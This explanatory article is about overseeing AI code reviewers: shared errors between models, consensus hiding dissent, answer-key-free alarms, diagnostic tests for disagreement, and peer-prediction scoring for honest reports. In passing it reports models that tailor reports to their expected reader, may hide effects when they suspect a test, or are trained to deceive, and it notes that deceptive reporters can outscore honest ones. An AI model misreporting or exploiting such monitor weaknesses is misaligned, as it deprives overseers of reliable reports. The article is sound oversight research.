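The company can calculate false agreement only if it already knows which changes are dangerous, in which case it would not need the models. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of the false agreement without knowing any right answers.

The method pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

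The method misses what the researchers call shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they both accept the true claim as well, and in the other 4 they both reject it. The method certifies 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because accepting one claim and rejecting the other looks the same as a correct verdict. The researchers prove that no method can do better using the verdicts alone, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would turn a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any answer.

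They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether claims from five datasets were true and recorded its probability of answering yes. The datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is favourable. They also trained probes to judge the same claims from the models' internal activity.

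Many models were biased towards yes, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for acceptance. After that, for the typical pair of models, the share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37% across the three datasets of longer texts. Without labels, the check certified that at least 2% to 11% were false. On simple facts, less than 3% were false. The claims came in pairs and half of them were false to begin with, so if two models had chosen one claim from each pair by tossing a coin, 50% of the claims they both accepted would have been false. A company whose code changes are mostly safe should expect a lower figure.

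The check works worst on the most consistent models. It certified 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' answers before the adjustment for yes-bias, but only 30% to 78% afterwards. On questions about a passage, it certified just 5% for one type of probe. That probe was trained on both claims in each pair to avoid contradictions, so most of its remaining shared errors were flips. The check also requires real opposites, because accepting both claims doesn't prove an error if both could be true.

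### Does it help to pair different families?

Pairing models from different families, as one might by choosing a second reviewer from another company, made their errors less correlated but had little effect on false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

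The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, false agreement is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Even with no correlation it would be 4%, because two models that make many errors will sometimes make the same one by chance. The measured benefit was even smaller, partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and these less accurate models appeared only in mixed pairs. When the researchers excluded them, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better with one type of probe and no better with the other.

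False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. The company would learn more by testing the two reviewers on past code changes than by checking who made the reviewers. Family was a poor guide in other studies too. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective size fell from 2.18 to 1.93. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models made similar errors in rough numerical estimates, with correlations of about 0.65 on the more robust measures. It found no detectable difference between pairs within a family and other pairs.

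Greater accuracy helped more. At the same overall acceptance rate, the first type of probe had a false agreement rate of 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. Nearly all of the difference came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because reading a model's internal activity made the verdicts more accurate. The verdicts were no more independent, and the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

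### Searching among the agreed claims

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on and about 0.65 on new datasets, where 0.5 is chance. For simple facts, checking the 10% of agreed claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious uncovered 78% of the false agreements on the original dataset and 38% on new ones. In some tests on new data, the detector did worse than chance.

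The detector did as well with one model's internal activity as with both. Shared errors therefore seem to leave no trace that can be found only by comparing the two models. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones found the errors better than the detector did, with an AUROC of 0.90.

These experiments used fixed claims, none about code, and models that answered without written reasoning. Models may share more or fewer errors when one reviews text the other wrote.

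### What pressure to agree removes

Aumann's theorem guarantees that agents who meet its conditions will hold the same opinion, but that opinion can be wrong. If two reviewers share a prior that gives too little weight to faults in the payment library, the theorem implies that they will agree on an estimate of the risk, and that estimate will tend to be too low. The results that connect agreement with accuracy concern the estimate that agents would reach by pooling their information, and a bad prior distorts that estimate too.

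Disagreement between fallible reviewers is useful because it flags some of their errors. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how easily discussion can remove this warning. Seven models from seven companies judged whether programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing each other's verdicts and reasons. One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the discussion, at least one model had dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

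When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's verdict, unanimity rose 80% as much as when they saw the other verdicts, so deference to the other judges was not the main cause of the increase. That comparison used a separate set of 280 programs. The round-by-round figures cover only the 291 of 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and those were easier than average. Still, the results suggest the company should save each reviewer's first answer and use those answers to decide which changes an engineer will check.

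In experiments with copies of the same model, communication itself had a clearer effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating copies with three that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Across three small models, debate increased the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. On questions that had initially divided the copies, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone.

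Agreement does reflect better information when one reviewer learns of a bug report from the other during discussion. The danger is in rewarding agreement itself. If the company trained its two reviewers to disagree less, their disagreements might fall from 140 in a thousand dangerous changes to 50, while the holes both missed rose from 5 to 50, without either model becoming more accurate.

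## How can an overseer find the cause of a disagreement?

A company that records its reviewers' disagreements can learn about their accuracy before anyone checks the code. Two reviewers' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, so if they give opposite verdicts on 20 of 100 changes, at least one of them is no more than 90% accurate. This holds regardless of the reviewers' priors, beliefs or honesty, but it requires each question to have one right answer, so it doesn't apply when reviewers disagree because a specification has a gap.

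### Alarms that need no answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this idea into "no-knowledge alarms". The user sets a minimum standard, such as answering more than half of the items of each kind correctly. The alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge meet that standard.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example in which two judges choose between two answers for each of 100 items. One judge gives the first answer 60 times and the other gives it 20 times. In code review, this could mean that one reviewer calls 60 changes safe and the other only 20. If 60 changes really are safe, the second reviewer has recognised at most a third of them, which fails the 50% standard. But nobody knows how many are safe. If only 30 are,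 the second reviewer could be right about 20 of the safe changes and all 70 dangerous ones, while the first could be right about all 30 safe changes and 40 of the dangerous ones. Both would then pass, so the alarm would not go off.

A higher standard would set it off. Let S be the number of safe changes, and let x be the lowest accuracy that either reviewer has on either kind of change. The second reviewer must recognise at least xS safe changes, so xS is at most 20. The first reviewer's 60 "safe" verdicts cover at most S safe changes and (1 − x)(100 − S) dangerous ones, so

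60 ≤ S + (1 − x)(100 − S) = 100(1 − x) + xS ≤ 100(1 − x) + 20.

This gives x ≤ 0.6. At least one reviewer is therefore right on at most 60% of the safe changes or at most 60% of the dangerous ones, regardless of how many changes are safe.

With three or more possible answers, Corrada-Emmanuel uses linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are whole numbers R(r | t), which count how often a judge gave answer r when the right answer was t. They must satisfy two sets of equations:

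- For each right answer t, the sum of R(r | t) over all r equals the number of items whose right answer is t.
- For each answer r, the sum of R(r | t) over all t equals the number of times the judge gave r.

For every possible count of items with each correct answer, the program looks for a solution in which every judge meets the standard. With 25 items and three possible answers, there are 351 such sets of counts. The alarm goes off only if none of them has a solution. The answer key's real counts are among the 351, so the alarm can't go off when every judge meets the standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this as a guarantee of no false positives.

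He demonstrates the alarm on 25 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a set that both people and models have graded. A judge can prefer the first response, prefer the second, or call a tie. A panel of the benchmark's authors gave these grades 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any standard above 46%, but his own counts don't support this figure. They are consistent with the following answer key:

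| Right grade | Items | Panel right on | GPT-4 right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second response better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Here both judges are right on at least two thirds of every kind of item, and no answer key would let both do better than that. If one did, there could be at most 5 items of the first kind, 14 of the second and 4 ties, which makes only 23. The alarm should therefore go off only if the standard is higher than two thirds. The logic is sound, but the published result overstates how sensitive the alarm is. Measured against human experts' votes, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, so a judge can fail badly without triggering the alarm.

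Comparing the judges item by item can reveal more than comparing their totals. Two reviewers who each call 50 of 100 changes safe have identical totals, even if they never call the same change safe. Corrada-Emmanuel provides further equations for such cases.

An alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault or explain the failure, and it doesn't go off if all the judges make the same mistakes, as in false agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel, who compares it to a smoke alarm, adds that the test itself may be at fault, since the human experts who graded MT-Bench agreed only about 80% of the time.

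### Six tests, one change at a time

To find the cause of a disagreement, an overseer can change one condition at a time and check whether the size of the disagreement changes. The tests that take the least effort come first, and they also remove noise that would make later results harder to interpret.

| Test | Which result favours which cause | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each instance many times and compare the averages | A gap that vanishes was sampling noise. One that remains has another cause. | An answer can be stable and wrong, and every run may share the same misleading wording. |
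| Give both the same files, in the same words and order | A smaller gap points to different information or framing. | Copies that receive identical text must agree on average, whether or not they are right. |
| Exchange probabilities over several rounds | Convergence suggests that each lacked something the other knew. A fixed gap suggests different priors, poor updating or a fixed report. | Models may simply assent, and honest agents may need more rounds. |
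| Allow more reasoning, or split the question | A smaller gap points to unfinished reasoning. | Both may reach the same mistake, and the parts may not be independent. |
| Run the same contexts on other seeds, checkpoints and developers' models | A gap that follows the model points to priors from training. One that follows the context does not. | Models from different developers share errors. |
| Change who will read the answer, or what it earns | A report that changes with the reader points to misreporting. | The new reader may be a clue about the facts, and a model that suspects a test may hide the effect. |

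### Two copies at 0.9 and 0.3

In an invented case, two copies of a model put the chance that a software change is safe at 0.9 and 0.3. The company first asks each copy 200 times. The copies' average answers are 0.84 and 0.38, and each copy's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. Chance would rarely move the difference between the averages by more than 0.04, so most of the remaining gap of 0.46 is real. The gap was likely to shrink from the original 0.6 because the company noticed this pair for its unusually distant answers.

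Stable averages don't mean that either copy is right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models the same questions 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. A model's most common answer was the same at both temperatures in 97.1% of cases, including on questions that the models usually got wrong.

Next the company compares the files. The first copy has the results of 40 successful tests, and the second has an old report of a bug in refunds. When both copies have both files, their averages are 0.76 and 0.52, so the difference in their information explains 0.22 of the gap.

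Different information can separate honest agents by much more than that, but Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, proved a limit on how often. If two agents share a prior and know different things, their probabilities differ by 1 − δ or more at most

2δ/(1 + δ)

of the time, for any δ below 1/2. A gap of 0.6 can therefore occur in up to 57% of cases, and a gap of 0.9 in up to 18%. There is no such limit for gaps of 0.5 or less. To see how the limit can be reached, suppose that four of every seven changes are safe, and that each copy can recognise a different two of the four. Each gives 1 for the two it recognises and 2/5 for the other five. On all four safe changes, one copy says 1 and the other says 0.4. A single pair of answers like 0.9 and 0.3 is thus compatible with different files and nothing else. If gaps that large turned up in 80% of reviews, the company would need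 another explanation.

The copies' instructions still differ. The first copy is told that a release manager who wants to ship today will read the answer, and the second is told that the security team will. The company leaves these instructions alone for now because making them identical would end the disagreement without showing what caused it.

The copies then take turns stating their probabilities, which are 0.74 and 0.54 after four messages. By Aaronson's arithmetic, honest agents could send about six messages on average that leave a gap of 0.2, so a gap of that size after only four messages shows little.

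Convergence would also have been hard to interpret. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes groups of models that exchanged probabilities for claims already known to be true or false. The smallest models grew more confident in both kinds at nearly the same rate, which suggests that they were accepting claims without using evidence. In groups of twelve, two of the larger models ended with average probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79 for false claims, while three others ended between 0.14 and 0.47. The company can check whether its models accept claims this way by including a few that it knows to be false.

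For the fourth test, the company splits the question into three parts and asks for the probability that each is sound:

| Part | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on refund amounts | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Payment signatures | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Currency units | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All three, if independent | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the currency units. When both copies have more time to trace how the code handles them, their estimates for that part become 0.72 and 0.62, and their estimates for the whole change become 0.66 and 0.56. Unfinished reasoning therefore explains about half of the gap that remained.

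The two copies have the same weights, so different training can't explain the rest of the disagreement. The company also runs both contexts on other models to see whether the gap depends on this model. An earlier checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) gives estimates of 0.64 and 0.53, and another developer's model gives 0.40 and 0.30. The gap is about 0.10 each time, so it comes from the contexts. If the reviewers had been two different models, and each had given the same estimate with either context, priors from training would have been the more likely cause.

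This test also shows that the other developer's model judges the change much more worrying than the copies do. If it had agreed with them, that would have been only modestly reassuring, because models can agree even when no answer is right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, with no correct choice. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35.

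Finally, the company swaps the readers named in the instructions. The first copy's average falls to 0.56 and the second's rises to 0.66. When both expect the same neutral reader, both average 0.61. The last 0.10 of the gap therefore comes from telling the copies who will read their answers. This difference could still be honest, because a copy might take the manager's hurry as a sign that someone has already checked the code. Dishonest models may be rare, so the company should rule out such explanations first, for example by telling the copies that nobody has checked the code.

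Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use a similar test in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They ask each question with and without a user's stated opinion and count how often the answer changes. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect score, because its answer never changes. This happened in two of their training runs, and they noticed only because accuracy on true-or-false questions had fallen to about 50%.

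Noise accounts for 0.14 of the original gap of 0.60, files for 0.22, the exchange for 0.04, unfinished reasoning for 0.10 and the reader for 0.10. These shares depend on the order of the tests. If the company had changed the readers first, that step might have closed more of the gap, because a copy that expects a security team as its reader may read a bug report more closely. The tests also don't establish that 0.61 is right, but they do give an engineer a reason to start with the currency units.

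### Scoring reports when nobody knows the truth

A company can encourage honest reports by rewarding accurate estimates, but sometimes it never learns the outcome. In those cases, it can use peer prediction, which scores each report by how it relates to other reports.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, add a third model, called the expert, which may be much weaker than the models it helps to score. The expert estimates the probability of the second reviewer's answer before and after it reads the first reviewer's. The first reviewer's score is

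log Pr(second answer | first answer) − log Pr(second answer).

If the first answer raises the expert's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.15, the score is about −0.69. The score is based on the idea that an honest, well-informed answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the reviewers and experts share a prior. No reviewer then gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. This proof, like Aumann's theorem, assumes a common prior. A second proof allows different priors but requires many reviewers and experts whose priors come from the same population.

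In the main trial, researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. But in one test with four participants, deceptive models outscored honest ones once half the group was deceptive. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

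Mytsyk and colleagues used a different method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the group will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If the group predicted that 45% would say "safe" and 60% do, each "safe" answer scores log(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29, and each "unsafe" answer scores log(0.40/0.55), or about −0.32, before the prediction score is added.

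The researchers treated 64 answers from one model to the same prompt as the respondents, so they could assume a shared prior. They used the scores to train a small model, SmolLM3-3B, to resist pressure from users. The share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of four other small models, only one improved significantly on the same questions, though some had changed few answers to begin with.

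The scoring rule has three weaknesses that matter to an overseer. If every member of a group confidently gives the same answer, the group earns zero, so training has no effect on it. A group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe earns as much as an honest one. The reward also favours what the model believes, even if that is wrong.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, score judges built from different models over batches of yes-or-no tasks. For each half of a batch, they count how often two judges both say yes, both say no, or split either way. They calculate

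(both yes × both no) − (first yes, second no × first no, second yes)

and multiply the results for the two halves. Counts of 4, 4, 1 and 1 in one half give 15, and counts of 3, 4, 1 and 2 in the other give 10, for a score of 150. A judge that always says yes scores zero, so the rule doesn't reward empty agreement. The proof that honesty pays best needs at least two judges and four tasks, as well as further assumptions. A judge that reverses every verdict would still earn the same score, because both results change sign.

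All these methods also need one reviewer's evidence to be relevant to another's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed grading scheme that failed because it didn't meet this condition. The score didn't depend on what the grader knew, so grading honestly could score no higher than giving the same grade every time.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) describes a related method, in which a model judges whether two reports describe the same source instead of which report is better. When the researchers altered reports to fool the evaluation, this method still separated faithful reports from problematic ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for models judging quality. But reviewers could defeat it by adding the same useless details to their reports.

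No method of this kind can reliably find the truth when models share errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested a rule that picks whichever answer is more common than the models predicted. On a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, the opposite of the rule's pick was right 80% of the time. On other sets, the rule did no better than chance. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results for plain agreement between different models. On every set of problems that wasn't too easy, it selected correct solutions better than any other method that didn't use the correct answers. The paper attributes this to models making different errors, which is easier when a problem has many possible wrong answers than when it has only one, as with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". If both code reviewers have learned the same false idea about refunds, each one's honest report will help predict the other's,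 and both will earn high scores for the same mistake.
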